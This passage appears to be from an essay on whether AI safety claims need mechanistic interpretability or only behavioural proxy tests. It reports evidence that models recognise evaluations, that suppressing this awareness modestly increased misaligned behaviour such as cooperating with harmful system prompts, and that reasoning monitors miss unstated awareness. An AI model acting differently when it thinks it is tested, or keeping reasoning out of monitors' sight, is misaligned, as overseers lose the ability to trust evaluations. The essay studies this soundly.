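Identifying mechanisms may seem unnecessary if the aim is safety. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses the view that interpretability can be wholly pragmatic, with success measured by behaviour on well-chosen proxy tasks. Barez and colleagues ask whether we would still need to understand a system's mechanisms if we could guarantee its safety in some other way. They also cite evidence that current mechanistic tools give AI agents investigating other models no clear benefit over behavioural testing alone.

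Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, gives the pragmatic view a precise form. An experimenter changes several components at once and records the change in the output. With many such measurements,

$$\tilde{y} = Ax + w,$$

where each row of $A$ lists the changes in one intervention, $x$ contains the effects to be estimated, and $w$ is whatever the linear prediction misses. The experimenter judges the estimate by how well it predicts new interventions, and adds interactions between components only if the simpler version fails. For refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, simply adding up the effects, after a correction for scale, explained 98.3% of the variation in new interventions. IOI in GPT-2 small needed an interaction term, because the heads' effects depend on one another.

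We think some safety claims don't require knowing how the model computes a signal. Someone who wants to know whether a probe works on the next checkpoint, for example, needs only an accurate prediction of its errors. But successful control of one quantity can hide changes in another. In a small model with two internal states, Erramilli found that an intervention could improve the target state while moving the other state more, even though the other state was supposed to stay fixed. An engineer who measured only the target would have missed this.

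The pragmatic view has more difficulty with inputs that the evaluation did not include. If a model shows no harmful behaviour in 10,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that kind of input is below about 3 in 10,000. But if 1% of the inputs in deployment are of a kind the tests never covered, the model could fail on all of them. Its overall failure rate could then be slightly above 1%, more than 30 times the bound. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* similarly argues that success on a proxy task supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations under which the model would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real objective.

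There is evidence that models distinguish evaluations from other inputs. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, although the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method that translates activations into text and trains a second model to recover the activations from the text. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the translations indicated that a Claude model recognised an evaluation on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. These figures are only suggestive, because a text can help to reconstruct an activation without describing it accurately. But they cast doubt on the assumption that the same process produces a model's behaviour in evaluations and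 in real use.

Anthropic tested this more directly on Claude Opus 4.6 by inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, while effects on other evaluations were limited (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). This could mean that the model would behave somewhat worse in deployment than in tests. It could also mean that the model recognises misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case the same mechanism would also protect it in deployment. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from behaviour in the original tests, but they could check whether the representations also become active during real attempts at misuse, and whether inhibiting them there has the same effect.

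Mowshowitz also reports that the intervention reduced how often the model said it might be in a test but, with some qualifications, had little effect on awareness it didn't mention. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar criticism of a later report, arguing that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and that monitoring the model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond examining a model's written reasoning.

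Methods that look inside a model can still fail on unfamiliar inputs. A circuit that researchers validated on evaluation prompts may not be the one that operates on other inputs, and Barez and colleagues note that steering vectors and internal monitors also degrade on new kinds of input. But internal access lets researchers put the network into states that the evaluation prompts never produce and examine parts that those prompts never activate.

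A defender of the pragmatic view could accept this and also require successful predictions about those states. We think that standard would be sensible, but it would no longer be an alternative to an identity criterion. To apply it to a second model, the defender would have to specify which interventions on the two models correspond and how closely their effects must agree, and that specification would be a criterion for when the models work in the same way.
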